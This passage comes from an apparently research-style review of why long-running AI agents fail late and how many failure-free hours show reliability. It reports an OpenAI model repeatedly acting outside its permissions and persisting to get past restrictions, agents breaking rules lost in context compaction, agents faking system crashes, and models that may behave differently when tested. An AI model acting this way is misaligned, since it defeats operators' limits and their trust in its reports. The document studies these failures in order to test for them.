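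Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether losing a rule changes what agents do. Seven models each received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, followed by some ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. The models never broke the rule in 189 attempts with the full record in view, but they broke it 30% of the time after one compaction. They most often broke rules specific to one organisation, and still usually refused requests they had been trained to refuse, such as revealing a customer's personal data.

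A further experiment with GLM-5.1 separated the effect of losing the rule from the effect of the record's length. The model never broke the rule when it had the full record of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time after a summary that omitted the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar result, with violation rates of 0% after a summary that kept the agent's limits and 87% after one that left them out.

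When Chen's harness restored the rules after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero. So compaction does no harm here if the rules survive it. The experiment also shows that a tester can produce this failure without a long run, by forcing a compaction after a few thousand tokens.

Rules lost in compaction don't explain every late violation. In the runs Salle and colleagues studied, cheating began before the first compaction. They suggest that breaking a rule could cause its loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to put it in the summary.

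### Small leftovers that pile up

Some mistakes do almost no harm until an agent has repeated them many times. In one AutoVend run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, including products that had sold nothing in that period. A single unnecessary order would hardly have affected the accounts, but Kimi K3 already had 2,158 units of one of the unsold products in the warehouse when it ordered 80 more. Storing the units it already had cost about 65 yuan a day at AutoVend's rates.

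An agent can also correct a mistake and then repeat it days later. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash made four restocking requests for more units than the warehouse held, got an error and fixed the problem. On day 168, it made the same four requests and fixed them the same way. In a test that ended before day 168, the first fix would have counted as a successful recovery.

The agent's own notes can decay in a similar way. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu and Ro (2026) tested six models with ten memory systems in 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. Information that an agent had to work out from earlier entries became unreliable as updates accumulated. A reply could still look normal when the memory no longer supplied the value it needed. The same wrong answer could come from failing to save, find or use a fact, and each failure needs a different repair.

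Agents can also leave computing resources running after they crash. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examined the code of 22 agent systems that create temporary computing environments or other resources that cost money. In 14 of them, the code allows those resources to keep running if something kills the agent's process, though the count doesn't measure how often this happens. One forgotten server costs little, but an agent that crashes every day could leave about 180 of them running in six months.

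### Restarts, expiry dates and other outside events

The same study found that 37% of the agent systems that need lasting memory lose it in an ordinary restart. It also found that 88.5% of the systems that run work in the background cannot resume an interrupted run.

A restart can come in the first hour, so it isn't strictly a late-onset failure. If restarts come at random, the risk per hour is constant, but a later restart can destroy more work. One in the first hour destroys an hour's work at most, while one on the seventh day can destroy nearly a week's.

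Failures that depend on a fixed date can appear only in runs long enough to reach it. In AutoVend, stock expires 30 or 90 days after it reaches the warehouse, and the agent pays a fine of 1,000 yuan for each expired item it sells. A run shorter than 30 days cannot include that mistake. Expiring passwords and access permissions would presumably cause the same problem for real agents.

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes how small changes to an agent's model, tools, data and permissions can add up over time until its output is unreliable, without producing an error message. The paper classifies these failures but doesn't report how often they occur.

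Wu's eight-week log is still the best long record of such incidents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, concludes from it that Wu's audits stopped known failures from recurring but couldn't predict new ones.

### Carrying on after a block

An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, rather than stopping or asking for help, makes more attempts the longer it runs. Suppose each attempt to get round a restriction has a 1% chance of success. An agent that gives up after three attempts succeeds 3% of the time, while one that makes 200 attempts succeeds 87% of the time.

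OpenAI met this problem with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. While a limited number of staff were using it under monitoring, the model several times acted outside its permissions to finish a task. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behavior. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, in one case for about an hour before it succeeded. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but were concerning when viewed as a sequence.

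OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, and reports that the model then stayed within its instructions for longer. A new monitor reviews the whole run, not just the latest action, and can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

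The account is good evidence that a set of tests can miss behaviour that appears in real use. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens or how long it takes, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, hours or incidents. Several changes came at once, so we can't tell how much the memory training contributed. A replay may also go differently each time, so good behaviour in a replay doesn't prove the problem is gone.

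OpenAI says that improving the model on the new tests made it behave more safely in use, so the tests seem to measure something real. But tests built from past incidents have the same weakness as Wu's audits, since they check for failures that someone has already seen. OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and argues for starting with limited, monitored use.

Less capable agents also keep going after they are blocked, with stranger results. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, eventually shortening its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked only once, too early. Rodriguez and colleagues, cited in the *Always-On Agents* survey, found that agents given impossible constraints invented outside problems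 and even faked system crashes. Giving those agents correct information partway through didn't stop them.

### Was the length of the run to blame?

Few studies can show that duration causes a failure, because that requires keeping the model, the task and the permissions the same and changing only how long the agent has been running.

| Study | What changes | What it can separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
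| Arike and colleagues | time spent on the first goal, and what fills the record | a long record from a record of bad examples |
| Chen | whether a rule survives the summary | a lost rule from a long record |
| Backlund and Petersson | simulated time, while the work stays easy | duration from difficulty, but not from repeated chances to fail |
| Akkil and colleagues | the model | the model from its surroundings |
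| Shi and colleagues | time, season and stock together | none of these |
| Wang and colleagues | the number of required steps | neither length nor difficulty, which rise together |
| OpenAI | the model, its tasks and the length of its work | none of these |

Chen's experiments also vary which model writes the agent's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An operator could therefore make an agent less safe in long runs just by changing the model that writes its summaries.

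OpenAI's incidents are harder to interpret. Duration played some part, because a ten-minute test would have missed the attempt that took an hour. But an hour is short for a model that can work for days, and earlier models gave up at the same obstacle. The new model's persistence probably mattered at least as much as the time it had. A two-hour test of it might have revealed the problem, even if a test of several hours on an earlier model would have found nothing.

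In studies that isolate a cause, the number of hours itself matters little. A rule disappears when the context is compacted, a goal fades after many steps of other work, and stock expires on a set date. An agent that works twice as fast reaches its first compaction in half the time, but its stock still expires on the same date.

None of these studies varies an agent's permissions while keeping everything else the same. This is a serious gap because developers tend to give agents more access when they give them longer jobs. An agent that can email its competitors or publish its work can do harm in its first minute, and if it first does harm in its fiftieth hour, the reason may only be that the opportunity came up then.

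## How many hours without a failure show that failures are rare?

If an agent runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, dividing failures by hours gives a failure rate of zero, which is almost certainly too low. The failure-free bound, which is the highest failure rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no failures in that time, is more useful. Its basic form assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that failures are equally likely in every hour, so it doesn't cover late-onset failures.

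### The rule of three

An agent with a constant hazard λ completes T agent-hours without a failure with probability exp(−λT). By convention, testers rule out any rate that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The limit is the λ at which exp(−λT) = 0.05, which is

λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. The probability that this agent's rate is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

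Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero. After 300 operations without a particular complication, the risk could still be 1%.

For a small number n of clean runs, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, gives 13.9% for 20 clean trials and 5.8% for 50. The rule of three gives 15% and 6%.

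A test with failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a higher one. If the expected number of failures is m = λT, the chance of seeing at most one is exp(−m)(1 + m), and the chance of seeing at most two is exp(−m)(1 + m + m²/2). These fall to 5% at m = 4.74 and m = 6.30, so the limits after one and two failures are 4.74/T and 6.30/T. The table gives the agent-hours needed to show that failures are rarer than a given rate.

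| Rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 474 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 3 million | 4.74 million | 6.30 million |

A single agent would take about 3.4 years to run 30,000 hours and 342 years to run 3 million. The pattern is the same for other units and confidence levels. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many episodes it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a simulated robot fails in less than 5% of episodes. It takes 45 episodes if there are no failures, 77 if there is one, 105 if there are two and 132 if there are three.

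These limits hold only if the tester fixes the length of the test in advance. Suppose a tester plans 3,000 hours, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,740 hours, hoping to see no more. An agent that really fails once per 1,000 hours can now pass either with no failures in the first 3,000 hours or with only one in 4,740, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Counting clean runs in a row has the same weakness. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent act without human approval after ten clean approvals. Ten clean actions leave open a failure rate of up to 25.9%. Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes 598 clean actions in a row, and an agent with a 0.5% failure rate would still fail five times on average in 1,000 unattended actions. If the count restarts after every failure, even that agent will eventually reach 598 in a row, after about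 3,800 approvals on average.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

The same exponential gives how long a test must run to find a failure that occurs at rate λ. The chance of at least one failure in T hours is 1 − exp(−λT). This is 63% after 1/λ hours, 86% after 2/λ and 95% after 3/λ.

An agent can be reliable enough to meet the standard and still be likely to fail the test. To show in 3,000 hours that failures are rarer than one per 1,000 hours, an agent must run without any. An agent that averages one failure per 2,000 hours has only a 22% chance of doing so, and one that averages one per 10,000 hours has a 74% chance. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent must average less than about one failure per 60,000 hours.

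A test with no failures also does little to distinguish a rare failure from a slightly rarer one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. If the model responds harmfully to none of them, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would get this clean result 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would get it 77% of the time, so a clean result is only weak evidence for the lower rate. By contrast, a clean result would be about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Kaur audited eight test suites and judged them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

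### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aircraft engineers had run into this problem by the early 1990s. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

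*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, uses a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours. On average, one copy of the system would have to run for 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that test budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

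Agents are much easier to copy. Ten thousand of them running at once would complete 3 million agent-hours in 12.5 days, although no single agent would have run for longer than that. Three billion agent-hours would still take 10,000 agents 34 years.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether finding and fixing bugs could replace the long test. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. (It is a coincidence that this matches the rule-of-three figure.)

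Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because testing finds the most frequent faults first. Each later fix takes longer and removes less risk. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once per 5,000 years of running.

Regulators responded in different ways. The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote relied on good development practice instead of numerical failure rates for software. British guidelines for nuclear plants didn't allow anyone to assume that safety software fails less than once per 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to have a separate protection system.

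*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the same statistics to driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 50% confidence that the car industry sometimes accepts for components, 64 million miles would be enough.

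Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than putting an upper limit on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. Crashes of all kinds are common enough that a few million miles can give a useful limit on their rate.

By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver, about 62% of the RAND figure. Even if there had been no deaths, that distance would rule out only death rates above 1.75 per 100 million miles. The cars' software has presumably also changed over those miles.

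### Runs that fail together

The rule of three assumes that each hour is an independent chance to fail. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of tasks and never fails on the rest. A tester picks ten tasks at random and runs the agent 100 times on each. If the 1,000 runs were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.004%. It is actually 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, because the test has only ten independent chances to include a task the agent fails. If no failures appear, the upper limit on the share of such tasks is therefore 26%, not the 0.3% that the rule of three gives for 1,000 runs. This example is extreme, but METR's results for GPT-5 were not far from it, since the model always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others.

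Failures can also come in bursts. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers, the overall failure probability x and the probability d that one failure follows another. The chance of n clean tests in a row is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − d)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

If a system has an overall failure rate of 1% (x = 1%) and the tests are independent (d = x), there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests (n = 300). That chance rises to 22% if half of all failures are followed immediately by another (d = 50%), and to 73% if 90% are. At d = 90%, failures arrive in bursts of ten on average, so 300 tests provide only about as many separate chances to fail as 30 independent tests. At d = 100%, the chance of seeing no failures is 99% however many tests are run, because a system that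 passes the first test never fails, so more testing adds no confidence.

The model itself may make the runs statistically dependent. Kaur notes that a model that detects a test may follow one policy throughout. A thousand trials without a failure could then provide little more information than one.

Dependence between failures also makes it unreliable to multiply two failure rates, a popular way to avoid long tests. If an agent attempts a harmful action once per 1,000 hours and a monitor misses one in 1,000 harmful actions, multiplying gives one missed action per million hours. That is right only if the harmful actions the agent attempts are no harder for the monitor to catch than other harmful actions.

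Butler and Finelli examined the same shortcut for systems in which different teams each write a program and the programs vote on each answer. Suppose each program errs once per 100,000 hours. Independent errors would coincide about once per 10 billion hours. If they actually coincided once per 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no coincidence, and the errors would seem independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

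### Failures the grader misses

If a grader catches only a fraction s of failures, a test that looks clean puts the 3/T limit on the failures it can catch. Those occur at rate sλ, so the limit on all failures is

λ = 3/(sT)

In Wu's eight-week log, automatic checks missed about 70% of the incidents. If checks catch only 30% of failures, 3,000 hours without a detected failure support an upper limit of one failure per 300 hours, rather than the one per 1,000 hours they would support if the checks caught every failure.

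Testers rarely know s exactly, but they can estimate it by planting failures and counting how many the grader catches. If it catches 18 out of 20, the best estimate is 90%, with a 95% lower limit of only 72%. Using 72% raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3.3/T to 4.2/T. The higher limit is safer, but combining two pessimistic limits makes the result more pessimistic than a 95% limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises excessive pessimism as a problem with the rule of three in general.

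An average s can hide kinds of failure that the grader always misses. A grader that catches every deleted file but misses every leaked password might have a fairly high s overall. Its s for leaked passwords is zero, so no number of clean hours can limit how often passwords might be leaking. Planted failures can measure s only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

### Tests unlike the real work, and agents that change

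An agent's failure rate depends on the work it does. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose an agent never fails on the kind of work in its test, but 5% of its hours in real use involve work the test left out, and it fails once every ten hours on that work. Its overall rate is one failure per 200 hours, even though the test showed no failures.

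Human oversight can make the same difference. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a record of approved actions measures the failure rate while a person is checking, but the operator needs to know the rate once no one is.

Testing the stages of a job separately can also mislead. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Testers start the agent at each stage in turn and see whether it completes that stage. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages.

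How reassuring this is depends on what happens after a failed attempt in real use. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failures show, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts. Agents on long jobs save files and notes, so the second case is often more realistic. The calculation also assumes that no hidden factor helps the agent through every stage at once.

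After any change to the agent, including a new model, prompt or harness, the earlier hours may no longer count. If a developer fixes the cause of a failure and the new version runs for 500 hours without failing, the limit from those hours alone is 3/500 failures per hour, or one failure per 167 hours. The earlier hours are evidence about the new version only if the fix introduced no new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident of that except by running the new version for a long time. They add that in some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

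### How much can prior evidence save?

The rule of three uses only the test results. To include what the tester knew beforehand, Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini first tried a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. After T clean hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is then

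T/(T + t)

With this prior, an agent that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 91% chance of running another 100 without one, a 50% chance of running another 1,000, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. After T hours without a failure, the same prior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/T per hour.

Earlier evidence can replace some testing. If it is worth b clean hours, the limit becomes 3/(b + T), though b is difficult to justify. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate above one per 10,000 hours, and whose earlier evidence is worth 20,000 clean hours, needs only 10,000 more.

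There is also no neutral way to leave out prior evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting recommendations. For example, a common alternative prior, proportional to 1/√λ, gives a limit of about 1.9/T, which would cut the required testing by more than a third without adding any evidence.

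A conclusion that failures are rare can also come almost entirely from what someone believed before the test. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they already gave it a 46% chance, so the test raises their estimate by just four percentage points.

A more cautious approach, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the tester for only part of a prior and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose the tester has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε, and wants 95% confidence that it is below b. In the worst case, all the remaining belief sits just above b, where a bad agent has the best chance of passing. The clean hours needed are then

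T = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(b − ε)

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%. The table uses ε = 1 in 10,000 hours and b = 1 in 1,000.

| Confidence before the test | Clean hours needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5,700 |
| 50% | 3,300 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

A confident tester needs about a quarter of the 3,000 hours that the rule of three requires, and a sceptical one needs nearly twice as many. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) apply this approach to driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out evidence about how a car's safety systems were designed and checked, which could justify some confidence before road testing begins.

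The obvious source of prior confidence in an agent is the record of earlier models. If a developer's last ten models all met the target, and nothing else is known, a standard formula gives the next one an 11/12 (92%) chance of meeting it too. In the example above, that would cut the test to about 600 hours. But showing that each earlier model failed less than once per 10,000 hours would itself have taken 30,000 hours without a failure per model. The new model must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such similarity for software. OpenAI's long-running model kept trying to get past restrictions where earlier models had usually stopped, so their good behaviour would have been weak evidence of how it would behave.

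Doubts about independence can make a longer clean record less convincing. Salako and Zhao considered a tester who thinks there is a 5% chance that failures come in clusters. Under the worst-case prior, meaning the most pessimistic one the tester's beliefs allow, confidence in the system rises with the number of clean tests, peaks, and then falls towards zero. After enough clean tests, the tester finds it easier to believe that the tests are too easy, or that the grader is broken, than that the system is so reliable. A real tester's confidence need not fall, because their prior may be less pessimistic.

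The companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), describes cases in which a record with a few failures justifies more confidence than a perfect one. Isolated failures are evidence that the tests can produce failures and that the grader can detect them. Planting known failures takes less effort as a check on the grader, but it can't show whether the tasks are too easy.

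## Can many short runs replace a few long ones?

With enough computers, a developer can finish 1,000 one-hour runs in an hour, while a 100-hour run takes 100 hours however many computers are available. Short runs therefore collect agent-hours faster, but they are as informative as long runs only if the hazard rate is constant. If the rate rises during a run, short runs miss most of the failures, and if it falls, they find more failures than long runs do.

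### The same 1,000 hours, divided differently

Suppose a tester can spend 1,000 agent-hours on 1,000 one-hour runs, 100 ten-hour runs or ten 100-hour runs. Let H(t) be the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up from the start of a run to time t. A run reaches time t without a failure with probability exp(−H(t)), so the chance of at least one failure in n independent runs is

1 − exp(−n × H(t))

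The table below gives the chance of seeing at least one failure. In every row, H is 0.1 at 100 hours, so 9.5% of 100-hour runs fail. The first three rows use the Weibull curve H(t) = 0.1 × (t/100)^k.

| Hazard rate | 1,000 runs of 1 hour | 100 runs of 10 hours | 10 runs of 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 99.8% | 92% | 63% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Rises (k = 1.5) | 9.5% | 27% | 63% |
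| Zero until hour 10 | 0% | 0% | 63% |

At k = 1.5, a one-hour run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, so it would take 10,000 one-hour runs to match the ten long runs. At k = 0.6, it would take about 158.

Short runs also give the wrong failure rate for long ones. A tester who measured the first-hour failure rate perfectly and assumed it stayed constant would predict that 99% of 100-hour runs succeed when the hazard rises over time (k = 1.5), and 53% when it falls (k = 0.6). The true figure is 90.5% in both cases, so the first prediction is too high and the second too low.

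NIST's handbook *Assessing Product Reliability* treats one tool running for 1,000 hours as equivalent to ten tools running for 100 hours each, provided the failure rate is constant. Samaniego and Chong's *On the Performance of Weibull Life Tests* (1999) describes what can happen when it isn't. Their example is a test meant to reject equipment that lasts 500 hours on average instead of the required 1,000. The testers start 28 units, stop at the 14th failure, and divide the total running time by 14 to estimate the average life.

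If the hazard is constant, the bad equipment should pass about 10% of the time. According to calculations from 1961 that Samaniego and Chong cite, it passes 46% of the time at k = 1.5 and 98.5% at k = 3. At k = 3, half the units fail by about hour 495, and the rest are close to failing when the test stops. The hours those remaining units ran without failing still count, so the estimated life is around 850 hours. If the testers wait for every unit to fail, the bad equipment passes less often than planned.

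### Short runs contain different work

The comparison above treats a one-hour run as the first hour of a 100-hour run, but in practice the two may contain different work. If an agent spends its first ten minutes reading files, 1,000 one-hour runs include 167 hours of reading files, while ten 100-hour runs include less than two. Short runs are therefore a good way to find mistakes in setting up a job or choosing a plan.

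Short runs can also cover more kinds of task, so they are more likely to include one that the agent always fails. This advantage shrinks if each long run contains many separate tasks.

Long runs give the agent time for work it never reaches in short ones. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up the software that runs AI models, compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter ones, using the same total computer time. The long run won 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On operators, which are small pieces of code, the best of four short runs did slightly better than the long run. Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three.

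In another study, cited by *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), coding agents in sessions of up to 100 million tokens improved faster at first than a series of independent attempts, but later fell behind. Both comparisons measure how good the result was, not how often the agent failed. A team that wants the best program for its money may be right to prefer short runs. But if it then deploys the agent for long runs, its tests won't have covered the hours when late-onset failures occur.

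### Nothing beyond the longest run

A test provides no evidence about the hours after its longest run unless the tester assumes something about how the hazard (the failure rate among runs that haven't yet failed) changes over time. Suppose testers know that exactly 90.5% of runs last 100 hours without a failure, and want to know what percentage would last 1,000 hours. A Weibull curve gives 67% if the hazard falls over time (k = 0.6), 37% if it stays constant (k = 1) and 4% if it rises (k = 1.5).

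Estimating k from the test takes more failures than a reliable agent is likely to produce. NIST's handbook says that fitting a Weibull curve requires at least two failures, and that estimates are usually reasonable only with ten or more. If 9.5% of 100-hour runs fail, getting ten failures takes about 105 runs, or roughly 10,000 agent-hours. The handbook also warns that two types of curve can fit a small set of failures equally well but predict failure rates that differ by orders of magnitude far from the test conditions.

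Even an accurate k applies only to the kinds of failure that occurred in the test. Many products have a "bathtub" curve, in which the hazard falls at first, stays level for a long time and then rises as parts wear out. A tester who saw only the initial fall would conclude that the product gets safer with age. An agent's hazard can also rise late in a run, when its memory fills up or something it depends on expires.

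Weak evidence suggests that early and late failures differ in kind even within 20 steps. In the delayed-reward experiment of *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, 43% of the agents that gave in during the first six steps attributed it to impulse or craving. Among those that gave in during the last six, only 16% did, and another 20% mentioned fatigue. The models may just have been writing what people write after a long wait.

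An operator can stay within the tested range by restarting the agent before its run exceeds the longest test. This works only if the restart returns the agent to its starting state. Similarly, Samaniego and Chong's method treats repaired equipment as new only if the repair was perfect. An agent that keeps its notes, files and half-finished work has not returned to its starting state, and its hundredth one-hour session on a project may carry many of the risks of a 100-hour run.

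### Estimating survival from runs of different lengths

Testers often have runs of many lengths, some of which failed and some of which ended without failing. The Kaplan–Meier method combines them into one survival curve without assuming the curve's shape. For each time at which a run failed, the tester calculates the share of runs still going that got past that time, then multiplies the shares together. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that this lets each case contribute for as long as it is known to be free of the event.

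Suppose a tester starts eight runs. Two have a 10-hour limit, one has a 40-hour limit and five have a 100-hour limit. Three of the runs with a 100-hour limit fail, at hours 4, 25 and 60. The other five reach their limits without failing, so they are censored.

| Hour | Runs still going just before | What happens | Estimated survival | 95% limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8 | one fails | 7/8 = 87.5% | 65% to 100% |
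| 10 | 7 | two reach their limit | 87.5% | unchanged |
| 25 | 5 | one fails | 87.5% × 4/5 = 70% | 34% to 100% |
| 40 | 4 | one reaches its limit | 70% | unchanged |
| 60 | 3 | one fails | 70% × 2/3 = 46.7% | 2% to 91% |
| 100 | 2 | two reach their limit | 46.7% | unchanged |

An estimated 47% of runs last 100 hours without failing. Counting all five runs that never failed as survivors would give 5/8, or 62.5%, but three of them stopped long before hour 100. Leaving those three out would give 2/5, or 40%, but would ignore their 60 hours without a failure.

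The limits use Greenwood's formula, given in *Using Quadratic Programming to Reconstruct Data*. If r runs are still going just before a failure time and d of them fail, the 95% limits are

S(t) × [1 ± 1.96 × √(Σ d/(r(r − d)))]

where the sum covers all the failure times so far. The failure at hour 4 adds 1/(8 × 7), or 0.018, to the sum, and the one at hour 60 adds 1/(3 × 2), or 0.167. A failure among three remaining runs therefore adds about nine times as much to the sum as one among eight. The formula is crude for so few runs, and the table cuts off upper limits above 100%. A common alternative that stays between 0% and 100% gives 7% to 80% at hour 60, which is hardly more useful.

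A single run can also greatly change the estimate at the end of the curve. If the run that failed at hour 60 had lasted to hour 100, the estimate at 100 hours would have been 70% instead of 47%. Ten times as many runs with the same pattern would narrow the limits to 33% and 61%, but would take about 3,500 agent-hours.

Medical statisticians have rules of thumb for where to stop such a curve. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests stopping when fewer than five patients remain in any group, which in this example means at hour 25. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* passes on a recommendation to stop a small study's curve when fewer than ten remain, a rule under which eight runs are too few to draw any curve.

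The same data can provide a separate curve for each kind of failure, which is useful because different kinds need different repairs. NIST's handbook advises treating a unit that fails in one way as censored for all the others, provided the kinds of failure are independent. Suppose the agent crashed at hours 4 and 25 and broke a forgotten rule at hour 60. The estimated share of runs that reach hour 100 would be 70% if only crashes could end a run, and 2/3 if only rule-breaking could. Multiplying these gives the same 47% as counting both kinds of failure together.

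### Why a run ended early

Like the simpler estimate for a constant hazard, the Kaplan–Meier method gives misleading estimates if runs stop because they are close to failing. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a drug trial because the drug is making them ill. In the eight-run example, if all three runs that stopped before hour 100 had been about to fail, the estimated chance of surviving 100 hours would be 2/8, or 25%. If all three would have lasted, it would be 5/8, or 62.5%.

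Limits chosen in advance avoid this problem, but agents often end their own runs. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) points out that when they do, charts of progress over time mix how long agents persist with how much they achieve. In three Infrathon runs it describes, agents had declared the work complete, but their scores rose by 7% to 25% when the harness pushed them to continue.

An agent that stops itself at hour 12 provides only 12 hours of evidence, even if its limit was 100 hours. Agents that finish early probably had easier jobs, so the remaining runs may be riskier than a typical run would have been after the same number of hours. Giving every agent a queue of jobs would keep more of them running to the limit.

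The tester should also choose at random which tasks get long runs. If the hard tasks all get 100 hours and the easy ones get ten, the curve will reflect both kinds of task for the first ten hours and only the hard ones after that.

A run that looks clean when the tester stops it may already contain an error that would later have made it fail. In 37 of the 88 failed runs in one of Wang and colleagues' collections, the error came before the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive. Checking the agent's files and accounts at the cut-off would catch some of these errors. The method also requires knowing when each failure happened, which a harness that grades only the final result doesn't record.

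### Mixing short and long runs

Since nobody knows in advance how an agent's hazard changes, a tester can split the hours between short and long runs. Suppose half of the 1,000 agent-hours go to 500 one-hour runs and half to five 100-hour runs. In the four cases of the first table, the chance of seeing a failure is 97% if the hazard falls, 63% if it is constant, 42% if it rises and 39% if it is zero until hour 10. Short runs alone do slightly better than this split if the hazard falls, but they are much less likely to find a failure if it rises, and they never find one that can't occur before hour 10. Long runs alone have a 63% chance in every case.

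Five long runs are still very few. Even if all five are clean, the failure-free bound allows 45% of 100-hour runs to fail. Ten clean long runs lower that to 26%, and 100 lower it to 3%. The rule of three also gives 26% for the 1,000 hours in ten clean runs, but it assumes a constant hazard. Long runs therefore don't give a tighter bound than short runs with the same total hours, but their bound holds whatever the shape of the hazard.

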